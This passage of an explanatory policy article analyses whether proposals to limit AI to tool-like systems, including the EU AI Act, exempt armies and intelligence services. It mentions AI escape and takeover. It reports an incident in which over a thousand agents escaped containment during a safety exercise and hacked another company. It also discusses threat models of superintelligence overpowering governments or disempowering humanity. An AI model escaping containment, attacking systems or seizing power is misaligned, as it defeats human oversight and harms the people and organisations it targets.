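# Military and state-security exemptions in proposals to restrict AI to tools

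## What are tool-only AI proposals, and what counts as a military exemption?

A tool-only AI proposal would let people build and use AI that stays under human control, and would legally forbid or cap anything beyond that. Most such proposals come from researchers and campaigners who fear that humans would lose all control of systems that are at once very capable, very broad and very independent. They want governments to set and enforce the limit, but governments also run armed forces and intelligence services, which have money, computers and their own reasons to want powerful AI. A military exemption is a rule that excludes some or all military and intelligence work from the limit.

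### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Nobody can ban what lies beyond tool AI without first saying where tool AI ends. The most developed answer is that of Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, sorts systems by three properties:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action. A system is strong in it if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
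- **Generality** is breadth. A strong system handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and learns new ones.
- **Intelligence** is competence at cognitive tasks, which other writers call capability. A strong system matches human experts at the things it does best.

Tool AI is AI that stays under meaningful human control because it lacks at least one of these properties, or because its makers limit at least one of them.

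Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, in one domain. A future self-driving car that outdrives every human would have both autonomy and intelligence, but they rate its loss-of-control risk as negligible because it can only drive. A system with all three properties could run a company or a research programme by itself. Aguirre could not list an existing example of such a system in March 2025, but Casper and colleagues report that frontier systems have since gained in all three properties.

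These properties are matters of degree, which makes it awkward to write a law around them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) takes the graded scale that engineers use for self-driving cars and applies it to AI agents in general, starting from a system that can do a single automated task. The properties also affect one another. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and very capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. So a ministry with a powerful question-answering model might need only some added software to turn it into a system that the plan forbids.

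Military readers are likely to misunderstand the word "autonomous". A ban on autonomous general AI would not cover an autonomous weapon that does only one job, such as a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. The gun's software picks out a missile on radar, aims and fires without a sailor's approval, and it does this better than any human. But it can't write code, plan a campaign or learn another job. Because it is so narrow, it falls well outside the forbidden combination in the three-property test, as the self-driving car does.

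Aguirre asks for meaningful human control as well as a missing property. He describes a design requirement, that people stay centrally involved and keep key decisions for themselves, and a guarantee requirement, that where a system does act alone, its builders can quantify the chance that it goes wrong and justify the figure. The gun arguably fails on design and might pass on guarantees. People disagree about whether a machine should ever fire without a person's decision, but that dispute concerns human control of lethal force, and settling it would not address general systems that carry no weapon. For example, an agent that ran an intelligence service's analysis, wrote its own software and planned its own operations could have all three properties without controlling a weapon.

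Nor does "tool" mean "safe". Aguirre's comparison is a chainsaw against a pet tiger. The ship's gun is a chainsaw.

### Ban, compute cap, liability, licensing

Plans use four instruments to hold the line, usually in combination.

Some proposals would ban the development of superintelligence outright. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the text of the best-known appeal for such a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in late 2025. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature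 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under either definition, an inspector has nothing to measure until the system exists. The draft treaty therefore includes a presumption that AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence.

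Those limits are mostly compute caps. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total FLOP used to train a model roughly measures how much computing went into it. Aguirre puts the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds, would need around a billion years to do that many. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware computes, and allows a second kind of cap, on how fast a finished model may run.

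Proposals differ on where to cap computation. Aguirre proposes 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for operation. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times lower, and would require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upward. They would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which would affect any agency that already has a strong model when the treaty starts. California's SB 53, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, but exceeding it brings duties rather than a ban.

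A limit on unmonitored hardware supports a cap on training compute by making illegal runs very slow, though still possible. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen of them, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. At a more realistic 50% efficiency, reaching 10²⁴ would take about four years.

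Compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a better model, so a fixed compute cap gets looser every year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research.

Aguirre would make developers of systems that are strong in all three properties strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for the harm their systems do even if nobody can prove carelessness. Executives would be personally liable in bad cases. Developers of systems that are demonstrably weak, narrow or passive would remain under the ordinary fault-based rules. He hopes the risk of having to pay such damages will deter companies from building the dangerous combination. That risk seems unlikely to deter an army, which has no shareholders and whose damages taxpayers would cover.

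Licensing requires permission in advance, and Aguirre's version is stricter for systems with more strong properties. A system strong in one property needs no approval for training. If a system is strong in two, the developer must register the training and, before release, get independent audits and approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Nothing above the compute cap is allowed until an international agreement lifts the cap. If the scheme applied to navies, the ship's gun, which is strong in two properties, would need registration and a safety case, and the state would be both applying for approval and deciding whether to grant it.

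### Four ways to treat the state

A plan can do one of four things about defence, intelligence and other government projects.

A tool-only proposal can treat military and state-security bodies in four ways. It can exempt them, cover them on the same terms as everyone else, or cover them on special terms. Under special terms, for example, the army might obey the same cap as a company, but inspectors with security clearance would check its compliance, and the register of its training runs would stay secret. Finally, the proposal can neither exempt them nor expressly cover them.

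The boundary between special terms and exemption is the one most open to abuse. A useful test is whether the limit still applies. A plan covers a defence laboratory if the laboratory may not train above 10²⁴ FLOP and only its inspector differs, but exempts it if a minister can approve training above that limit. A plan that forbids companies to build autonomous general AI and gives the work to a government project also exempts that project, however many safeguards surround it.

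Exemptions also differ in what they cover. An exemption by actor covers a body, such as the armed forces. An exemption by purpose covers work done for an aim, such as defence, whoever does it. An exemption by activity covers a type of act, such as weapons testing. People tend to conflate the three. Aguirre, in a note on the EU AI Act, writes only that "military AI is exempt", which leaves unclear whether the exemption depends on the user, the aim or the act.

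An invented case illustrates the difference. Suppose an army hires a private contractor to train a general autonomous agent to plan the army's supplies, using more compute than the cap allows. The army deploys the agent for this work. It later tests the agent as the controller of a missile battery on a firing range, and also lends it to the civil authorities to organise flood relief.

| Stage of the project | Exemption for the armed forces (actor) | Exemption for defence (purpose) | Exemption for weapons testing (activity) |
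|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor trains the agent above the cap | Limit applies | Exempt | Limit applies |
| Army uses it to plan supplies | Exempt | Exempt | Limit applies |
| Army tests it with the missile battery | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Army runs it for flood relief | Exempt | Limit applies | Limit applies |

Under the actor exemption, the contractor breaks the law, but the army could have legally done the same training in its own data centre, which is a strong incentive to move the work in-house. The purpose exemption lets the contractor go ahead, but its scope depends on how strictly the drafters word it. If the work must be *exclusively* for defence, a plan to lend the agent out for floods could disqualify the training from the start. If "for defence" is enough, a company with both a military and a civilian customer might get its whole model exempted. The activity exemption is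 by far the narrowest in this case because it never permits the training, so there would be no agent to test.

Activity exemptions can cover non-military work. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the body's director considers safe. Some of these activities could exceed the training cap under supervision.

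### Why silence is ambiguous

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify who must obey it. One natural reading is that armies may not build superintelligence either, since the statement lists no exceptions. But the statement isn't a law, and a government could respond with a statute that binds only companies and claim in good faith to have done what the signatories wanted. One signatory is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, but we can't tell from his signature which reading he had in mind.

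A rule can exempt the military without saying so, depending on whom it names. In Aguirre's example of how the United States might begin, the executive branch asks "all companies" within its reach to stop training runs above the cap. A laboratory inside a defence ministry is not a company, so the rule would bind the contractor in the invented case but not the army's own data centre, just as an explicit actor exemption would. Elsewhere in the same essay, Aguirre asks governments to cap the compute behind any AI model's output, wording that leaves no such gap.

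A broader noun, such as "person," doesn't necessarily cover the government. In *Return Mail, Inc. v. Postal Service* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a patent law that allowed a "person" to start certain challenges to a patent but did not define the word. The court applied a "longstanding interpretive presumption that 'person' does not include the sovereign" and held that the Postal Service, a federal agency, could not bring such a challenge. The case concerned a right rather than a prohibition, so it is only an analogy for an AI limit, but it shows how an American court may read a statute that doesn't mention the government.

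Drafters can prevent this with a definition. California's Public Resources Code section 21066, as Public.Law prints it, defines "person" to include companies, cities, the state and its agencies, and, "to the extent permitted by federal law", the United States. That limit matters because the armed forces and the main intelligence agencies are federal.

A treaty that binds states covers their militaries by default. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, "Each Party" agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. A party is a state, and its army and intelligence services are parts of that state, so the first promise covers them without naming them. The second covers military contractors within the state's jurisdiction. Under that wording, a government that wanted its army left out would have to negotiate an express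 exemption with the other parties.

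## What do the main proposals say about armies and intelligence agencies?

Few of the main tool-only plans expressly exempt the armed forces, and only slightly more expressly cover them. Most were written with AI companies in mind. Whether an army or an intelligence agency would have to obey usually depends on the word a plan uses for those it binds: "companies" in one, "each Party" in another, "person or entity" in a third. Some authors have been clearer about state projects in their other writing, which helps to explain what they want but wouldn't bind a defence ministry.

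### Aguirre caps models, but his example starts with companies

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has no military exemption, and he criticizes the EU AI Act for having one. The best evidence that his plan covers armies is a table of risk tiers in its appendixes. The prohibited top tier consists of "any model" above his compute cap, whoever owns the computers.

When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data), Aguirre adds the new computing to all the computing that went into the original. So an intelligence agency couldn't take a commercial model that was already close to the limit, train it further on secret files and count only the computing it added.

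The appendixes also give an example of how governments might implement the cap, but its wording focuses much more on companies. Suppose an American army data centre wants to train a general autonomous agent above the cap.

The first step is for the executive branch to ask companies to stop such training. The request would extend to foreign companies that do business in the United States or use American-made chips, but not to the army. This exemption is a bit odd, because the government would cite national security to pause training by every large developer except itself. Washington could lift the pause if other countries declined to take similar steps.

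American rules would follow within about a year. Companies would have to register their large training runs, and the army would again be exempt. But the rules would also require chip manufacturers that operate in the United States or do business with its government to build controls into their specialised hardware. Chips in a very fast cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the cluster's custodian would report its total computation to a US agency.

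Aguirre probably mentions business with the government because procurement gives Washington leverage over manufacturers. But his example makes no provision for selling the Pentagon chips without the controls, so the army's own hardware could be subject to a cap that no law had applied to the army. The controls might mean very little, though, if the governor were an official in the defence ministry.

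In the later steps, the countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The chips then also report directly to the new agency, and the limits it agrees with the signatories become legally binding in their countries. At that point the army's project looks illegal, and the agency can see how much computing the army does.

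Other parts of the appendixes are hard to apply to the state. Executives would be personally liable, but there is no equivalent for generals or ministers, and the licensing rules don't specify which authority would have jurisdiction over a defence ministry.

Aguirre addresses defence directly in discussing national security. He proposes a state programme to develop secure AI and accepts that AI may end up in weapons, but I see no sign that he exempts either from the cap.

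A government programme complies with the same rule as a company if it builds controllable tools below the cap, and a weapon complies if its software is narrow.

Aguirre's general rule covers armed forces on the same terms as everyone else, while the first step of his example leaves them out. The general rule deserves more weight, since he offers the example as only one way to implement it. But legislators tend to borrow concrete wording, and a legislature that copied the first step would exempt the army.

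### MIRI's draft agreement binds the state itself

Under Article I of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each state party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means". It must also prevent such development within its borders and jurisdiction. Because the promise covers seeking to develop superintelligence, an intelligence agency could put its state in breach just by starting to pursue such a project.

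Nobody knows exactly which step would produce superintelligence, so Article I also forbids activities, described in later articles, that materially advance toward it. Most of the practical restrictions come from the compute thresholds and the limits on research.

The article has a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives different duties to states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Scher and colleagues don't create a comparable class of states that may keep superintelligence. They do give the United States and China more power than other members, as the first two members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The parties can also change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If the United States and China wanted room for their own military projects, changing the thresholds would be an obvious way to get it.

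Article IV(4) names only civilian exceptions, though its list is open-ended. Article VIII restricts AI research but leaves application-specific research legal. These provisions seem to depend more on whether the work is narrow and safe than on who pays for it. Software that helps a ship's gun track missiles might well qualify, but a navy couldn't get an exception for a general planning agent solely because it is part of the military.

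Armies could keep using much of their AI under this agreement, which mainly restricts training and allows continued use of existing models. An army could use a current general model to plan its supplies, although any large cluster of chips would have to be in a monitored facility. It couldn't train a much larger replacement. Training a medium-sized one would require approval from the coalition's authorities, which many general staffs would resent.

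Under the agreement, intelligence agencies would also help to find the world's AI chips by tracing supply chains, monitoring power consumption and using their usual methods of collecting secrets. If a state or a rogue actor worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but Article XII allows them to go as far as cyber operations and military action.

So the same services would have to obey the limits and enforce them on others. An agency that hunts for hidden data centres, or plans to disable one, would have an incentive to argue that it needs better AI than its targets have. The draft does not permit it to build such AI on those grounds.

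Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main ways the agreement could fail. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power. They also admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement and that sensitive information could leak. They don't offer a military exemption, though it would have been an easy way to reduce both drawbacks for American negotiators.

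Their reason is that superintelligence would endanger everyone, no matter who builds it or where. If that's right, an army's project is dangerous for much the same reasons as a careless company's, even if the army is careful. The argument is weaker for someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals or terrorists, since a well-guarded government laboratory might reduce that risk.

One possible condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. Governments would be involved, but the project would come after the halt and under international supervision, so it would not let each army continue developing AI during the halt.

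### ControlAI's treaties leave no room for a national project

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, also wants a treaty between states. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, has worked on several versions of the idea, including *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The signatories would also commit to avoid an AI arms race, which would be hard to reconcile with exempting their own armies from the cap.

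Miotti took a different approach to government projects in another 2023 paper, with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, including national armies. The proposal therefore exempts a state project, but a non-military one that several governments would support and no state would own alone.

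ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, using national prohibitions and licensing, and then to build international institutions, including a joint research laboratory called GUARD. This order matters for armed forces because the national laws would cover an army only if its country's legislature wrote them that way, while a later treaty would bind the states that joined it, including their armies.

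Miotti has since been more explicit about governments. His June 2026 *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing superintelligence. He wants the United States to prohibit it at home and to pursue an agreement under which each member ensures that nobody develops it domestically. Members could respond to violators outside the group with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

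He addresses his argument to people who work in national security. Armies and the rules that govern them assume that humans control the most dangerous weapons. He thinks a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower any government's security forces, including those of the government that built it. On this view, an army that asks for an exemption is wrong to expect that it could control such a system.

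The essay clearly rejects a state exemption, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't amend any of the plans. It also concerns only superintelligence, so an intelligence service could agree with all of it and still want an autonomous general system somewhat short of superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and PauseAI name no developer

The public appeals are much shorter than the treaties and leave more questions unanswered. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 doesn't specify who must obey its prohibition. Miotti points out that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, supported it, as Admiral Mullen did, but their support doesn't establish whom the prohibition covers.

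Lawmakers can use such an appeal for purposes its signatories never discussed. A March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's call in its findings, but would instead impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres.

PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This demand, too, describes an activity without naming who does it, so read literally, it would stop an army's training run as well as a company's. PauseAI wants an international agreement to carry out the pause, and a treaty would probably settle whether armies are covered, because it would bind states. But PauseAI also wants individual countries to act without waiting for a treaty, and the wording of their laws would then determine whether their militaries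 had to pause.

Both appeals count as silent on armies. Read literally, their core demands seem to cover armies because neither makes an exception, but a government could easily escape a restriction that is only implied.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, later proposed an actual ban on superintelligence with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. They announced the legislation on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It still had no number then, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk says the bill was introduced on 3 September, but that day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders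 floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the full text wasn't out.

The bill has a permanent prohibition, a temporary pause and a licensing system, and these could affect the government differently.

The prohibition has the broadest wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The Department of Defense is an entity in ordinary English, but whether it is one in American law depends on how the statute defines the word and how courts read statutes that don't mention the government. The summary doesn't mention federal agencies, the Pentagon or its contractors.

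The definition of superintelligence also matters to the armed forces. Sanders and Casar's summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This would cover AI at roughly human level, including the kind of general agent that an intelligence service might want for analysis. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If the later text did drop "match", the permanent ban would start at a higher level of capability and rule out fewer systems for the armed forces and intelligence services.

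The alternative definition covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. It's hard to believe the sponsors would want the Pentagon to build such a system, but a court would still need wording that applied to the Pentagon.

The pause would cover systems above a compute threshold, starting immediately and lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, as Stan reports, companies would need the department's charter to build or sell advanced AI. This requirement appears to cover defence contractors, even those whose only customer is the army. If the army trained the same model with its own staff, there would be no company to charter. Unless another part of the bill covers agencies, the Pentagon would have a reason to bring the work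 in-house, as it would under the first step of Aguirre's example.

The approval rules may contain another gap. According to Roll Call, firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before "public deployment". An intelligence agency doesn't deploy its secret systems to the public, so if the bill requires approval only for public release, a classified system might never need it, even if a private firm built it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports only that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which would be a stricter rule.

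The bill also targets what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar presented this part as a ban on systems that display such characteristics. That is a reasonable ban for companies, but the US government designs nuclear weapons in its own laboratories, and a ban that covered them would stop them from using AI that can help with this work. Since this would have a large and immediate effect on a lawful military programme, one would expect the bill to expressly include or exempt the laboratories.

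Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The penalties would seem to apply to employees of a contractor that broke the ban, unless the bill exempts defence work. It's much less clear whether they would apply to a federal official who ordered or ran a forbidden project.

The sponsors have talked almost entirely about companies. Their announcement aimed the bill at "AI oligarchs" and cited an incident in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders has said that Congress can't let a handful of technology executives write their own rules. These statements show that he worries most about the companies and their executives, but they aren't evidence that he wants to exempt the Pentagon. The phrase "no person or entity" doesn't prove that he wants to bind it, either.

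It is therefore unclear whether the prohibition, the pause and the penalties apply to federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Contractors seem more likely to be covered, at least by the charter requirement. The bill also directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Such an agreement could bind the United States as a whole, even if the bill itself doesn't bind federal agencies.

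None of this is likely to be tested soon. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In the week of the bill's release, President Trump, who commands the armed forces it might restrict, told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the military race to go on

Some people who take the dangers seriously don't think states will agree to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect military competition over AI to continue and advise governments on how to survive it. They want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but also to strengthen their own armed forces with AI.

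In the plan proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, fear of each other restrains governments. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. The plan calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. An army's project would break no general ban and could go as far as rival powers were willing to tolerate.

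This proposal sets no general limit from which to exempt anyone, so it isn't a tool-only proposal with a military exemption. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, cites it on the danger that AI could undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first, and would also let states disrupt a dangerous project by force. Under MIRI's agreement, however, the attacking state has also promised not to build superintelligence.

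Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could fairly reply that such promises are worth little between rivals, and that a plan should start from what armies will actually do. But their own plan is also weak, because it relies on each government noticing a rival's secret project in time and on everyone roughly agreeing on which projects are intolerable.

### Comparison of the plans

The table's fourth column covers the case of an army that trains a general system beyond the plan's limit, using its own staff and data centre.

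| Plan | Who must obey | Exceptions | The army's own project | Treatment of the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's general rule | Anyone with a model above the cap | None for defence | Forbidden | Covered on the same terms |
| Aguirre's example, in the Keep the Future Human appendixes | Companies at first, signatory states later | None stated | Outside the first request; later limited by chip controls and treaty | Left out at the start by wording |
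| Scher and colleagues | Each state that joins | Named ones are civilian; the list is open-ended | Forbidden | Covered on the same terms |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Signatory states | No military exception in its main provision | Forbidden | Covered through the state |
| MAGIC | Everyone outside the consortium | The consortium's own laboratory | Forbidden | National armies covered; a joint state project exempt |
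| *A Narrow Path* | Developers under national law, then states under a treaty | Depends on the national laws | Forbidden once the treaty applies | Covered through the state at the treaty stage |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | None stated | Depends on the law that follows | Silent |
| PauseAI's core demand | Not specified | None stated for defence | Depends on the law that follows | Silent |
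| Sanders and Casar | "No person or entity"; companies need charters | None in the summary | Unsettled | Unsettled; contractors probably covered |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody, as there is no general ban | Not applicable | Allowed, but rivals may sabotage it | Military competition continues |

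## How do the EU AI Act and other AI rules exclude national security?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, expressly excludes military and state-security work, which few tool-only plans do. The Act bans a short list of practices such as social scoring, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and gives makers of general-purpose models some separate duties. It isn't a tool-only law, because a company that met all of these rules could still build autonomous general AI. The exclusion matters because anyone drafting a stricter law in Europe would probably start from its wording. Aguirre's remark that the Act exempts military AI is roughly right, though the exemption depends on what the AI is for, regardless of who runs it.

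### What Article 2(3) excludes

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion is in Article 2(3), which is reprinted with the latest changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the article's opening provision, the Act doesn't apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.

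The EU AI Act's main exclusion covers three steps: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Act doesn't apply to these steps "in so far" as they are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use one's own, so a ministry puts a system into service when it starts using one it built for itself.

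Despite the word "exclusively", a single civilian customer does not end the exclusion for everybody, because "in so far" allows the same software to be inside the Act for one use and outside it for another. *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the details. Recitals guide courts but create no duties of their own. If a company supplies a system for both defence and civilian purposes, the system is within the Act and the company must comply. An army that buys the system may still use it for defence outside the Act, and so may an army that adopts a product made only for civilians, "with or without modification".

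The phrase "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" extends the exclusion to private firms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, so it covers a contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. For the same reason, if an army lent out its supply-planning agent for flood relief, the Act would apply to that use even if soldiers operated the system.

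The Act normally covers foreign providers and users of AI if people in the EU use the output. The last part of Article 2(3) exempts a system if nobody has marketed it or put it into service in the EU and its output is used there only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Without this exemption, an American company that used AI to analyse satellite images on servers in Virginia and sent its reports to the Polish general staff could have to comply with the Act.

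Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) name AI *systems and models*. A model is the trained network, and a system is the usable product that someone builds around it. The difference matters for tool-only plans. Suppose a contractor sells a ministry a bare general-purpose model, which the ministry's engineers then turn into a planning system. On a literal reading, the system is excluded but the sale of the model isn't. The contractor would reply that the reservation of national-security powers protects the sale anyway, and a court might well agree, but the wording doesn't settle it.

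Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before marketing or first use from the Act, for civilian companies as well as armies, but the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions. A training compute cap would apply at a stage that the Act mostly leaves alone. Drafters of a cap couldn't simply copy Article 2(3), because there may be no market or user when a training run starts, and the only evidence of purpose would be the developer's stated intention.

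### The legal reasons for leaving defence out

In the recital, EU legislators justified the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military work, they also argued that public international law, which governs defence policy, is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security, they also cited the operational needs of the services and the national rules that already govern them. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, accepts this reasoning and calls the exception "duly justified".

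Article 4(2) divides powers between the EU and its members. It gives France no reason to exempt its own army from a French law, and it doesn't prevent member states from signing a treaty that covers their armies. The Act is therefore a weak precedent for exempting armies from a tool-only plan adopted as a national statute or a treaty.

The article also leaves some military matters under EU law. The EU regulates defence procurement, and in a 2021 case about a Slovenian army guard, its Court of Justice held that EU working-time rules can apply to soldiers on ordinary peacetime duties.

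The appeal to international law is stronger for weapons than for general AI. The laws of war already govern whom a soldier may attack and with what precautions, whichever tool the soldier uses. They set no limit on how capable or autonomous a planning system in an army's data centre may become, so the more appropriate framework has few rules for the kind of project that most worries supporters of tool-only plans.

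### How governments widened the clause

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that even this was unclear. It asked whether "military" covered activities that don't require lethal force, such as peacekeeping, conflict prevention, stabilising a country after a war or helping other states fight terrorism.

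Later in 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, broadened the clause by explicitly excluding national security, and cited Article 4(2) as the reason. This extended the exclusion to civilian intelligence and domestic security services, whose work isn't military in the ordinary sense. The exclusion in the Council's November 2022 position covered the military, defence and national security. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that this reflected the wishes of a number of member states.

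France pushed hardest to exclude security and defence from the AI Act, according to minutes of closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) drew on more than 100 documents from these meetings in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

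The European Parliament resisted the national security exemption until the final negotiations in December 2023, which lasted a day and a half. Someone who negotiated on its side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". This history suggests that an exemption for armies tends to expand to cover intelligence services, and then the private firms that work for both. It also suggests that governments would probably ask for the same exemption from a much stricter limit on AI.

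### Why police work stays inside the Act

Police forces also protect the public from serious threats, which makes the line between law enforcement and national security hard to draw. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences, including preventing threats to public security. The Commission reads the Act as always covering AI that authorities use for these purposes, as well as the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

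The European Commission uses the Court of Justice's definition of national security, which is the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. It does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts.

Terrorism is also a crime that police investigate, but the Court says a threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general, permanent risk of disturbances and serious offences. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that this distinction helps much in practice. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), she argues that it depends partly on time, since a national-security threat must be present or foreseeable, and that a developer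 can't know in advance which kind of threat a product will be used against. Police and intelligence services also increasingly work together.

The Commission's examples show that the task can determine whether the Act applies. The Act doesn't apply if an intelligence agency asks a private operator to identify faces in a crowd in real time to gather intelligence. If the police run the same software on the same crowd to find a robbery suspect, the Act's restrictions on live face recognition apply in full.

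### One model, sold to civilians, adapted for a ministry and lent to the police

A hypothetical European company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to the public as an office assistant. A defence ministry later pays the company to adapt it for analysing intelligence reports, and after a year lends the adapted system to the national police.

| Step | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
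| Company trains and tests the model in its laboratory | Mostly no | Development before marketing is outside the Act |
| Company sells the model and the assistant to civilians | Yes | Ordinary commercial supply |
| Ministry uses the unmodified assistant for defence planning | No, for that use | A civilian product may serve defence outside the Act |
| Company adapts it solely for the ministry | No, for the adapted system | Exclusive defence purpose; a private firm is covered too |
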